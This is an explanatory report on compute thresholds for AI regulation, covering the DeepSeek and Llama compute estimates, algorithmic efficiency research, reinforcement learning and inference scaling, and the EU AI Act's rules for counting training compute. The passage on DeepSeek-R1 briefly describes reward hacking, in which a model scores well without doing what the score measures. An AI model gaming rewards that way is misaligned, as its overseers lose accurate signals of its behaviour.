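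6 × (4.9 × 10^10) × (3.3 × 10^13) = 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Tokens | Pre-training compute (FLOP) | Share of 10^25 | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 33% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 25% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | 97% | 10% |

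V4-Pro is 3% below the European threshold by this sum, which is too close to tell which side it is on. The sum omits part of the attention mechanism and everything after pre-training, which together could easily add more than 3%.

DeepSeek estimates that V4-Pro trails the leading models in reasoning by only about three to six months, so a threshold of 10^25 FLOP might miss a model close to the frontier. V4-Flash shows how much methods and data have improved. Its pre-training took about a quarter less compute than the original V3's, but in DeepSeek's internal tests, its base version (the model before any later training) beat the base version of V3.2, an updated V3, on most benchmarks.

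### Measuring algorithmic efficiency

Researchers usually measure algorithmic efficiency by how quickly the compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated this rate from 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023. Each model was scored on how well it predicted text from Wikipedia articles or the Penn Treebank, an older collection used in language research.

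They started with the Chinchilla formula and assumed that better methods act like extra parameters and extra data. A model with N parameters from a later year would perform like an older model with more:

N_eff = N × e^(a × years)

D_eff = D × e^(b × years)

The constants a and b are the yearly rates of improvement. Ho and colleagues replaced N and D in the formula with the effective quantities and looked for the constants that best fit the scores. Because compute is proportional to N times D, the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the two rates. If effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12, effective compute would double every 8 months.

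In Ho and colleagues' preferred fit, the compute needed for a given loss halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months. That is a fall by a factor of 2.7 a year, with a range of about 1.8 to 5.3. The estimate covers pre-training only, so it leaves out gains from fine-tuning or better prompting. The benchmark data were noisy, and they compared around 90 versions of the formula before choosing one.

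Other estimates are much higher. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites a range from 3x to 60x a year. The paper examines how governments could keep the ability to halt AI development, and Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is concerned with extreme risks from AI.

Some of the spread may come from researchers using different measures, since loss on a fixed text and scores on a modern benchmark can improve at different rates. A developer that is catching up can also copy published methods and distil from models that already have the ability, which the leader could not do. It may therefore use far less compute than the leader did, even if the underlying training method has not improved as much.

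### Gains that depend on scale

Gundlach and colleagues question whether a single yearly rate exists. Ho's analysis implies a gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. To find the sources of that gain, Gundlach's team replaced components of a small modern Transformer with older ones and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most replacements increased the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

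The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains since the LSTM, the design that preceded the Transformer, gives a predicted total of 21.7-fold, but the measured total was 7.9-fold. Even with other innovations from the literature included, the total gain at small scale was less than 100-fold.

The missing gains seem to come from improvements whose benefits grow with compute. When the team trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes, the Transformer's advantage was about 8-fold at a relatively high loss and 29-fold at a lower one. Switching from Kaplan's allocation rule to Chinchilla's also saves more at larger scale. Extrapolating to 2023 compute levels, the team estimated that these two changes account for 88% of the efficiency gains it could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

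The measured rate of progress then depends on which architecture is the baseline. Suppose a Transformer is 10 times as efficient as an LSTM in small runs and 100 times as efficient in large ones. A developer that scales up the same Transformer design from small runs to large ones becomes ten times as efficient relative to LSTMs but no more efficient relative to Transformers. Some apparent progress could therefore come from larger training runs. Gundlach and colleagues also mention Whitfill's argument that correcting for this kind of bias could lower Ho's total by about a factor of ten.

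The models in the scaling experiments had at most 29 million parameters, so the conclusion about 2023 requires extending those curves across many orders of magnitude. The finding that gains were modest at small scale is therefore better supported than the estimate of how large they become at larger scale.

### How a fixed threshold loses a capability

If the rate is constant, its effect on a threshold is easy to calculate. Suppose a capability took 10^25 FLOP in 2023. At 3 times a year, it takes 27 times less compute in 2026, or about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP. The table gives the result for four rates within Barnett's range, with costs calculated at the price Heim and Koessler used, about $7 million per 10^25 FLOP.

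| Efficiency gain per year | Gain over three years | Compute needed in 2026 (FLOP) | Cost of computing | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 27 | 3.7 × 10^23 | $260,000 | Slightly more than GPT-3 |
| 6 times | 216 | 4.6 × 10^22 | $32,000 | A seventh of GPT-3 |
| 16 times | 4,096 | 2.4 × 10^21 | $1,700 | Less than a hundredth of GPT-3 |
| 60 times | 216,000 | 4.6 × 10^19 | $32 | A fifth of the smallest GPT-3 version |

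Even at the lowest rate, a model with the same capability could be far below the European threshold by 2026. The threshold would have had to fall by a factor of 27 to keep covering it.

The highest rate, 60, is hard to believe over three years. It implies that someone could train a model as good as the best models of 2023 for about $32, using less compute than a 125-million-parameter model took in 2020. That rate might hold for a short period or a particular benchmark, but we can't simply compound it. Gundlach's findings are another reason to be cautious about all four rows. If the best methods save less at small scale, each further cut in compute also removes some of the efficiency gain, so the compute requirement falls more slowly than a constant rate suggests.

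Barnett sees this erosion as a serious danger in a system where governments would ban training above a threshold and monitor all large groups of chips. As methods improve, unmonitored chips could become sufficient to train dangerous models. He argues that control through compute would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics card were ever enough. The system he describes therefore also restricts research that makes training more efficient.

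### Why a threshold can still find the leaders

The largest developers can use better methods too. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used to train notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. A developer that trained a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2023 and kept to that pace would use about 6.9 × 10^26 in 2026. If efficiency also tripled each year, the new model would be as good as one trained with about 1.9 × 10^28 FLOP using 2023 methods. The efficiency gains would let the developer build a better model, and its training compute would still be far above the threshold.

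The threshold therefore no longer covers every model with the capabilities of 2023, but it still covers the largest runs. That is enough for choosing which models to test, as Transformer proposed, but not for a rule meant to cover every model with a known dangerous ability. Scale-dependent gains would strengthen the case for watching the largest runs, since they help developers with big budgets most. The threshold's main weakness is that a close follower such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro can be a few months behind the leaders with a fraction of the compute they may be using.

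Heim and Koessler point out that as efficiency improves, lowering a compute threshold would keep the same capabilities covered but bring in more developers with fewer resources, and the burden on them is a reason to raise it instead. They also think efficiency gains set only an upper limit on how fast a threshold should fall, because a model with a given capability becomes less dangerous if society gets better at defending itself against that capability.

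### Effective compute

Effective compute is meant to adjust a compute total for better methods. It is the amount of training compute a developer would have needed to reach the same performance with the methods of a reference date. If a developer doubles its training compute and switches to a method twice as efficient, effective compute rises fourfold.

Companies have used effective compute to decide when to test a model. Heim and Koessler cite as an example Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, an earlier version of the company's safety rules, in which effective compute can set the checkpoints for evaluation. This makes sense inside a company because it knows its own methods, can compare a new model with its previous ones, and can measure performance during training. An increase in effective compute can then prompt new tests even when it came from a better method and raw compute barely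 changed.

A law would have to apply the same measure to every developer, and estimates of efficiency vary too widely for that. If efficiency tripled each year, a run of 10^25 FLOP in 2026 amounts to 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP of effective compute relative to 2023. If it rose 16-fold each year, the same run amounts to 4.1 × 10^28 FLOP, about 150 times as much. A single official rate would also be unfair to individual developers, since their methods differ widely at any one time.

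Measuring each model's performance would avoid the need for an official rate, but the law would have to define performance. Test loss changes smoothly and is relatively easy to measure, but it is no closer to actual risk than training compute. Benchmark scores are closer to practical abilities, but they can jump suddenly and are easier to manipulate. The result also depends on whether the evaluator tests the model before or after fine-tuning.

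Effective compute is also harder to predict before training than a raw total, because it depends on how the finished model performs. It can be harder for outsiders to check, too, because they may need confidential information. Publishing it beside the raw total could reveal how far a company's methods have advanced. Heim and Koessler call the measure promising and would like a standard version based on an agreed set of benchmarks, but in 2024 they advised regulators not to use it yet.

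## 2024 to 2026: reinforcement learning and compute spent at use

Effective compute still gives each model a single value, fixed when training ends. Using a single value became harder to defend in September 2024, when OpenAI released an early version of o1. OpenAI had trained this model with reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) includes two charts of o1's accuracy on the AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students. Accuracy rose with the compute used for reinforcement learning and with the compute the finished model used to answer. Both charts have a logarithmic compute axis, but the announcement gives no totals in FLOP.

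### Longer answers and repeated attempts

A model with N parameters uses about 2N operations for each token it writes. If it writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning where a direct answer would take 100, it uses about 100 times as much compute. Reinforcement learning makes the extra tokens useful. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. This doesn't require people to write examples of reasoning for the model to copy. OpenAI says o1 learned this way to correct its mistakes, split hard steps into simpler ones, and try another approach when one fails.

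Another way to spend inference compute is to ask the same question many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, a hundred independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one right answer. Someone then has to find that answer, which is easy if a program can check each attempt. Otherwise, the usual method is to take the most common answer, which fails when a particular wrong answer is more common than the right one. Lecture slides from Stanford (2026) report that this method raised the score of Google's Minerva model on a mathematics test from 33.6% to 50.3%, and that the gain levelled off before 100 attempts.

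OpenAI's results show how much the checking matters. OpenAI trained a version of o1 further on programming and entered it in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, which allowed 50 submissions per problem. Submitting 50 of the model's programs at random would have earned 156 points on average. Choosing them using test cases and a learned scoring function earned 213. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection beforehand, the model scored 362, above the gold medal threshold, because the contest's grader in effect selected the best programs.

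The table gives some of OpenAI's results for a single answer and for a vote among 64. The science questions come from GPQA Diamond.

| Model | AIME, single | AIME, vote | Physics, single | Physics, vote | Biology, single | Biology, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% | 59.5% | 68.6% | 61.6% | 63.2% |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 56.7% | 89.4% | 89.5% | 65.9% | 73.7% |
| o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% | 92.8% | 94.2% | 69.2% | 68.4% |

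Using 64 times as much compute on each question raised the AIME score of GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier model, by only four points. A single answer from o1 scored 65 points higher. The improvement also varied by subject. It was 33 points in physics but less than 8 in biology, though with only 19 biology questions, one answer changes a vote score by five points.

### DeepSeek-R1's published method

OpenAI did not explain how it trained o1, but DeepSeek described its approach in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek started from the base version of V3, whose pre-training took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and first produced R1-Zero through reinforcement learning alone.

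For each question, R1-Zero wrote 16 attempts. A program gave each a reward for a correct final answer, and another for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format. Training then compared each attempt with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, and consider only the reward for correctness. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the correct attempts more probable and those in the wrong ones less probable. If all 16 attempts are correct, or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the correctness reward. Training therefore needs problems that the model solves on some attempts but not all.

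Over 10,400 updates, R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% with voting. Its answers also grew steadily longer, although neither reward depended on length. After 8,200 updates, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens, and both the score and answer length jumped. Part of the gain therefore came from the model spending more compute on each answer. How large that part was cannot be determined from the published score.

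R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. To build R1, DeepSeek first trained the V3 base model on a few thousand readable examples, then ran reinforcement learning with an added reward for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered performance. It then trained the model on selected answers and other text, including writing tasks, before a final stage of reinforcement learning. That stage used separate models to score answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. DeepSeek used these scores in only the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 updates, because longer training against them could lead to reward hacking, where a model finds ways to score well without doing what the score is meant to measure.

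Reinforcement learning is easiest to extend where a program can check the result, as in mathematics and code. Software exploits are also easy to check, but laboratory procedures are harder to check, so the same amount of reinforcement learning may not increase the risks from each equally.

### A curve that levels off

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of processor time looking for a scaling law for this stage. Most of the work took place at Meta. They held back 1,000 mathematics problems from training, had the model attempt each one 16 times at regular intervals, and fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of correct answers:

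R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the initial pass rate and A is the ceiling the curve approaches. C is the compute used for reinforcement learning only, measured in processor hours, not FLOP. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

Pre-training studies normally use a power law, here A − D / C^B. A third option is a straight line against the logarithm of compute. In the invented example below, the pass rate starts at 20%, the ceiling is 65% and B is 1. The power law has the same ceiling and exponent, and the straight line matches the S-curve's slope at the curve's midpoint.

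| Compute relative to C_mid | S-curve | Power law | Straight line in log compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 24.1% | Below zero | 16.6% |
| 1 | 42.5% | 20.0% | 42.5% |
| 10 | 60.9% | 60.5% | 68.4% |
| 100 | 64.6% | 64.6% | 94.3% |
| 1,000 | 65.0% | 65.0% | Above 100% |

At high compute, the S-curve and the power law are almost the same, and each tenfold increase in compute removes about 90% of the remaining gap to the ceiling. They differ at low compute, where the power law gives impossible scores. This is a serious problem for forecasting, because forecasters have only the early part of a run to work from.

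In Khatri and colleagues' largest run, with an 8-billion-parameter model, the pass rate levelled off near 65%. They fitted an S-curve and a power law to the data between 1,500 and 50,000 hours. The S-curve gave a ceiling of 64.5% and the power law gave 100%. When they left out the data from before 5,000 hours, the power law's estimate fell to 74% and the S-curve's stayed the same.

The S-curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours also predicted the rest of the run, up to 100,000 hours. For Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model from Meta's Llama 4 family, a fit to the first 16,000 hours remained accurate up to 45,000. These forecasts were good, but they extended a run only two- or threefold from its own earlier results, whereas OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss from separate models with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute.

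The ceiling depends on the model, the set of problems and the training recipe. In one set of experiments, more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. Allowing longer answers also raised the ceiling, though it slowed progress at first. Some methods that looked better in short runs fell behind in long ones. Scout outperformed the smaller model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute, so a stronger starting model can replace much of this training.

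### Whether the ceiling is general

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, found a power law with no ceiling. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on mathematics problems and fitted the share of wrong answers, L:

log L = −k(N) × log C + E(N)

The slope k(N), which describes how efficiently a model of size N learns, rises with size but begins to level off above 32 billion parameters. A fit to the smaller models predicted the learning efficiency of the 72-billion-parameter model well, which is a different test from predicting how a single run will continue. The formula also fitted Llama 3 models. With the total amount of training fixed, using the same problems 25 times did not clearly hurt performance, but models overfitted at 100 repetitions.

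Taken literally, this law implies that the share of wrong answers falls towards zero. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) show that limited data can make it hard to tell whether a ceiling exists. They fitted the S-curve and the straight line to the first 200 updates of two runs with the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, then continued both runs to 350 updates, nearly doubling the compute. The two curves were often almost indistinguishable over the first 200 updates. After that, the run trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the run trained on mathematics and code levelled off as the S-curve predicted.

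Their forecasts were reliable for mathematics and for average scores, but much less so for coding and planning. Tan and colleagues likewise found little improvement outside mathematics, and that larger models became worse at a logic puzzle. A developer can forecast progress on the kind of problem it trains on, but these curves are weak evidence about a dangerous skill it did not train for.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* connects reinforcement learning to the older scaling laws through chess experiments. The team trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. Pre-training loss predicted the score after a given amount of reinforcement learning. Models pre-trained on more tokens also gained more from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. A 1-billion-parameter language model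 showed the same pattern in mathematics. Pre-training compute therefore remains informative even when much of the visible improvement comes from later training.

### Exchanging training compute for inference compute

Reinforcement learning can use compute in training to reduce the need for repeated attempts later. Cheng and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning on how many problems they solved in one attempt and how many they solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. The most common result, especially in mathematics, was that the first number rose and the second fell. Training made the base model's occasional solutions much more likely on the first try, but lost some rare ones. BoxNet, a puzzle that the base model rarely solved, was one of the exceptions. The single-attempt score there rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share solved within 1,024 attempts rose from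 34% to 51%.

Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference*, estimated how far several techniques let developers trade training compute for inference compute. Roughly, a developer could use a tenth of the training compute by using ten or more times as much compute on each use. Each technique works only over a limited range, which is widest when answers are easy to check. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, found that a small model with extra inference compute could beat a model 14 times larger at the same total compute, on problems the small model could already solve some of the time. On the hardest problems, more pre-training was a better use of compute.

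Those limits follow from the formula for repeated attempts. If a model has a one in a million chance of success on each attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in a thousand attempts is only about one in a thousand. If its chance on each attempt is zero, it stays zero however many attempts the model makes.

Whether the exchange is worthwhile also depends on how many answers someone needs. A model with 37 billion active parameters, like DeepSeek's, uses 7.4 × 10^17 FLOP to make 1,000 attempts of 10,000 tokens each:

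2 × (3.7 × 10^10) × 10^4 × 10^3 = 7.4 × 10^17 FLOP

That is less than a four-millionth of V3's pre-training compute. It would cost about 50 cents at Heim and Koessler's price, but several dollars is more realistic because generating text uses chips less efficiently than training does. A company that answered 10 million questions this way would use more than twice the compute of V3's pre-training. Someone who wants a single answer, such as a way to break into one computer system, can pay for more inference on that question than any company would offer to all its users.

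### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

In September 2025, Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 was probably trained with less compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released earlier the same year. OpenAI has not published a total for either model. The estimate fits Transformer's account of a chip shortage at OpenAI. Epoch AI expected the decline to be temporary.

GPT-5 was nevertheless more capable than GPT-4.5, so ranking the two by training compute puts them in the wrong order. This doesn't affect a threshold that both models exceed, but it is a problem for Transformer's proposal to raise the threshold whenever tests find nothing dangerous. A regulator who had tested GPT-4.5, found it safe and moved the threshold just above it would not have required any tests of GPT-5.

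### Three arguments about regulation

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that the effects of additional inference depend on where it happens. If it happens mainly when customers use a model, capability depends on how much they spend, and a threshold on training compute loses much of its purpose. The first models to match human workers might also be too expensive to run in large numbers, which would give society more time to adapt. If it happens mainly inside a company, as part of training, the effects are less clear. A model could reason at length, learn to reach the same answers more quickly, and then repeat the process. Outsiders might see little of the progress.

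Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, focuses more on how regulators find the models that matter. When progress required ever larger pre-training runs, they could watch a few companies with enormous data centres. If other methods work as well, more companies can reach the frontier. Because the AI Office, the European Commission's unit for enforcing these rules, cannot evaluate every candidate, Caputo expects the 10^25 figure to serve as the actual cutoff, not just a presumption. He thinks it may miss the source of reasoning models' abilities unless regulators interpret the Act's wording on cumulative training compute very broadly.

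That last point applies more strongly to inference than to reinforcement learning, which is a form of training because it changes a model's parameters. When Caputo wrote, several companies were reportedly disappointed with their latest pre-training runs, and he cited a limited supply of text as a likely cause. Leading models then used about 15 trillion tokens, out of an estimated world stock of 300 trillion. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has since been trained on 33 trillion, so the supply of text has not stopped pre-training from growing.

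In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) extend the argument to every improvement made outside the model: inference compute, software built around the model, and restricted assets such as classified data. Their examples of inference compute include a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o3-mini with a technique for combining many attempts, and DeepSeek-V3.2, which beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. For software, they cite a Chinese state-sponsored group that built a complex system around Anthropic's Claude Code in 2025. A developer testing its model before release cannot anticipate everything that others will build with it.

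Goemans and colleagues want testers to ask what someone with given resources could get a model to do in a given time, rather than look for an absolute limit to its abilities. They would keep rules for models but also regulate the systems built on them and the cloud services that run them. Nine of the 11 authors work at Google DeepMind, which would share some of the responsibility it now has under this scheme. Their argument weakens the case for pre-release testing as well as for compute thresholds, so it is no reason to replace one with the other.

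Large inference budgets also favour the richest developers, which own the most chips. If the strongest results require both a leading model and a great deal of inference, the companies above a training threshold will usually be the first to get them. Ord drew the related conclusion that models whose weights anyone can download matter less if few people can afford to run them well. Goemans and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion, because extra inference can bring a freely available model closer to the frontier and is far cheaper than pre-training. Both can be right, since running such a model for millions of users requires a lot of expensive hardware, but misuse may require only a few good answers.

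### How much of training is reinforcement learning

Defenders of thresholds can answer part of the criticism by including reinforcement learning in the count. In a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommend counting all computation that directly contributes to updating a deployed model's parameters, with specific exclusions. They accept that the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened. The study partly revises the earlier view of Heim, one of its four authors, that regulators should focus on pre-training.

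For R1-Zero, the wider count would have made almost no difference. Khatri and colleagues put its reinforcement learning at 100,000 chip-hours, or 3.75% of the figure for pre-training. In operations, the share is probably smaller. DeepSeek's settings imply about 5.3 million attempts. If every one had run to the maximum length, they would have come to about 2.1 × 10^11 tokens. Allowing 10 operations per active parameter for each token, to cover generation, training and the reference model that DeepSeek used, gives:

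10 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (2.1 × 10^11) ≈ 7.8 × 10^22 FLOP

Reinforcement learning used an estimated 2.4% of the compute spent on pre-training V3. The estimate omits part of the compute for attention, which grows with answer length, but most attempts were far shorter than the maximum. Reinforcement learning raised the model's total compute from 33% to 34% of the European threshold, while its AIME score rose fivefold.

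Generating attempts takes more chip-hours per operation than training on them, because a model has to generate one token at a time, which leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle. Khatri and colleagues used 64 chips to generate attempts and 16 to train on them in their standard set-up, although generation accounts for only about 2 of the 8 operations per parameter for each token. A threshold in FLOP therefore gives reinforcement learning less weight than a threshold in chip-hours would.

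Reinforcement learning's share of compute has grown since. Khatri and colleagues report that reinforcement learning compute rose more than tenfold between o1 and OpenAI's next major reasoning model, o3, and rose by a similar factor between xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4. If it grew tenfold from the generous estimate for R1-Zero, a model like V3 would reach 41% of the European threshold. If it grew a hundredfold, the model would reach 110%, and reinforcement learning would make up about 70% of the total. In the chess experiments, the best share for reinforcement learning in a 20-million-parameter model rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew, which suggests that developers have good reason to keep increasing the share.

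The leading companies have not disclosed how far they have gone. Erben and colleagues found in 2025 that DeepSeek was the only developer of reasoning models that had shared detailed information about its training methods or how it divided its compute.

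## 2025 and 2026: counting compute and revising the threshold in the European Union

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. Developers then needed to know their training compute to determine which duties they had, but Article 51 contains no method for calculating it. The European Commission had published its interpretation two weeks earlier in *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

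### A lower threshold at 10^23

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that shows "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The Commission decided it could not list those tasks precisely, so it used compute and type of output instead. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Its developer must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The heavier duties for systemic risk begin at 10^25 FLOP.

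The Commission chose compute because it combines the number of parameters and the amount of training data in one figure. The recitals of the Act mention models with at least a billion parameters, and the guidelines describe 10^23 FLOP as typical for a model of that size trained on a large amount of data. By the 6ND rule, such a model would need:

10^23 / (6 × 10^9) = 1.7 × 10^13 tokens

That is about 17,000 tokens per parameter, compared with Chinchilla's 20. Training a billion-parameter model at Chinchilla's ratio would use only 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, which is less than a hundredth of one percent of the compute used for Llama 3.1 405B and about 1/800 of the threshold. The 10^23 threshold therefore reflects how heavily developers now overtrain small models. The Commission's eight reference models have 600 million to 3.8 billion parameters and were trained with 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP,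 according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*.

The Commission had proposed 10^22 in its public consultation. It raised the figure tenfold after deciding that several of its original examples, which academic groups and non-profits had trained purely for research, did not represent the models the Act should cover.

A speech-transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP is above the threshold and produces text, but it isn't general-purpose if transcription is all it does well. A model below the threshold can still count as general-purpose if it is unusually versatile. The European Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy for generality and may take benchmarks into account later.

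### What goes into the total

The systemic-risk threshold applies to the "cumulative" compute used for training. Recital 111 of the Act explains that this covers activities meant to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, and it includes generating synthetic data (training text written by a model). Many cases remain unclear. In their study for the Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues propose counting an operation if it directly updates the final model's parameters, or if it creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. They apply the rule as follows:

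| Computation | Counted? |
|---|---|
| Attempts that a model generates during its own reinforcement learning | Yes |
| Abandoned experiments | No |
| Synthetic text that could be used to train any model | No |
| A fixed teacher model in distillation | Running the teacher counts, but training it does not |
| Merging models that share a base | The base counts once, plus the separate training of each model |
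| A mixture-of-experts model assembled from existing models | Only the compute of the largest one |

The row on reinforcement learning can greatly change a total. AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to generate each move and 10^11 to train on it. Leaving out the compute used to generate moves would understate the total more than 500-fold.

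Erben and colleagues would leave out reusable synthetic text, partly because nobody can reliably audit where a dataset came from, but they acknowledge that recital 111 of the law counts synthetic data. The Commission's guidelines are also stricter than their proposal about distillation. The compute counted for a distilled or quantised model (one whose parameters are stored less precisely) must include the compute of the original, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). A small model distilled from one above the 10^25 FLOP threshold would therefore exceed it too, however little training it had of its own. This prevents developers from using distillation to hide compute, but it also treats a weak distilled model as if it were as capable as the original.

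Erben and colleagues would also let developers skip detailed tracking of operations that together make up less than 20% of total compute, unless the regulator asks for it. The reinforcement learning that turned DeepSeek-V3 into R1-Zero would qualify, even though it raised the model's score on a mathematics exam fivefold. It used an estimated 2.4% as much compute as pre-training.

### When a modified model counts as new

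Many companies adapt models that others have built. Under the guidelines, such a company takes on a provider's duties only if its modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. Even then, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it has to document only its own changes and any new training data.

A third of the original training compute is a high bar for a large model. For Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, a third is 1.3 × 10^25, more than the systemic-risk threshold. For DeepSeek-V3, it is 1.1 × 10^24, about 14 times the estimate for R1-Zero's reinforcement learning. If another company had carried out that reinforcement learning, it would not have become a provider under this test. The rule spares small businesses, but it relies on compute where compute is least informative, because changes made after pre-training can add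 a lot of capability with very little computation.

Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* describes a fallback for companies that can't know or estimate the original compute. If the original model has systemic risk, they use a limit of a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. This limit can be oddly low. If a developer had secretly used 3 × 10^26 FLOP, a company that knew this would face a limit of a third of that figure, or 10^26, which is 30 times higher than the fallback.

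### Two ways of measuring

The guidelines' annex describes two ways to estimate training compute, one from the model's architecture and the other from the hardware. The architecture-based method is the 6ND rule. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) = 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Erben and colleagues compare this with a more detailed calculation that includes the part of attention the rule omits. About 5% of the training used passages of around 131,000 tokens, and the rest used passages of about 8,000. The detailed total is 4.06 × 10^25, only about 7% higher.

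The hardware-based method multiplies four quantities:

compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × training time

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips actually achieve. It is usually between 20% and 60% for language models, because chips spend time waiting for data or for the results of earlier steps. Meta used 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each with a peak of close to 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. Assuming 40% utilisation and 70 days of training, or 6.05 million seconds, gives:

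16,384 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (6.05 × 10^6) = 4.0 × 10^25 FLOP

The close agreement depends on those assumed values. An outsider who knew only the number and type of chips would have to use typical ranges. Large runs usually last two to four months, so the total could be from 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP (60 days at 20% utilization) to 1.0 × 10^26 (120 days at 60%). The whole range is above the European threshold, but the top is six times the bottom.

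The two methods agree more closely when developers disclose more information. Across 23 models with enough disclosed to use both, the estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. A difference of that size would not change whether Llama 3.1 405B exceeds the threshold, but it could for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The architecture method gives 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP for that model, just below the threshold, and a hardware estimate 1.4 times higher would be 1.4 × 10^25, above it. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers report both figures and that regulators use the geometric mean, which in this case would be 1.15 × 10^25. This would place the model above the threshold without establishing which estimate is more accurate.

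Each method also has practical drawbacks. An architecture-based estimate can show how much compute each training technique used, but it reveals the size of the model and its dataset, which companies often keep secret. A hardware-based estimate reveals less, but it can't easily separate operations that count from those that don't when both run on the same chip. It also misses work done on another company's chips, such as generating training data through a paid service. Using a chip's 16-bit peak speed for a run in 8-bit arithmetic would also halve the estimate, because halving the number of bits typically doubles the peak speed. Erben and colleagues mainly favour the hardware method for regulation, with the architecture method as a check.

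Outsiders can rarely do either calculation for the leading closed models, because their developers don't publish training compute. The Act requires providers to record it and give it to the AI Office on request, but not to make it public. To check the declared figures, Erben and colleagues suggest using cloud companies' records, protecting whistleblowers and investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. Such investigations would produce many false alarms, because compute efficiency varies so widely that an honest developer with good methods could look like one that had under-reported.

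The timing of notification is another problem. The two-week period starts when a provider knows its model will exceed the threshold. Erben and colleagues think a provider can be reasonably certain of this shortly before the main training run, when it has fixed the design and committed its chips. But there is no model to test at that point, so a provider that wanted to argue that its model posed no systemic risk would have to rely mostly on comparisons with existing models.

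### The proposal to raise the threshold

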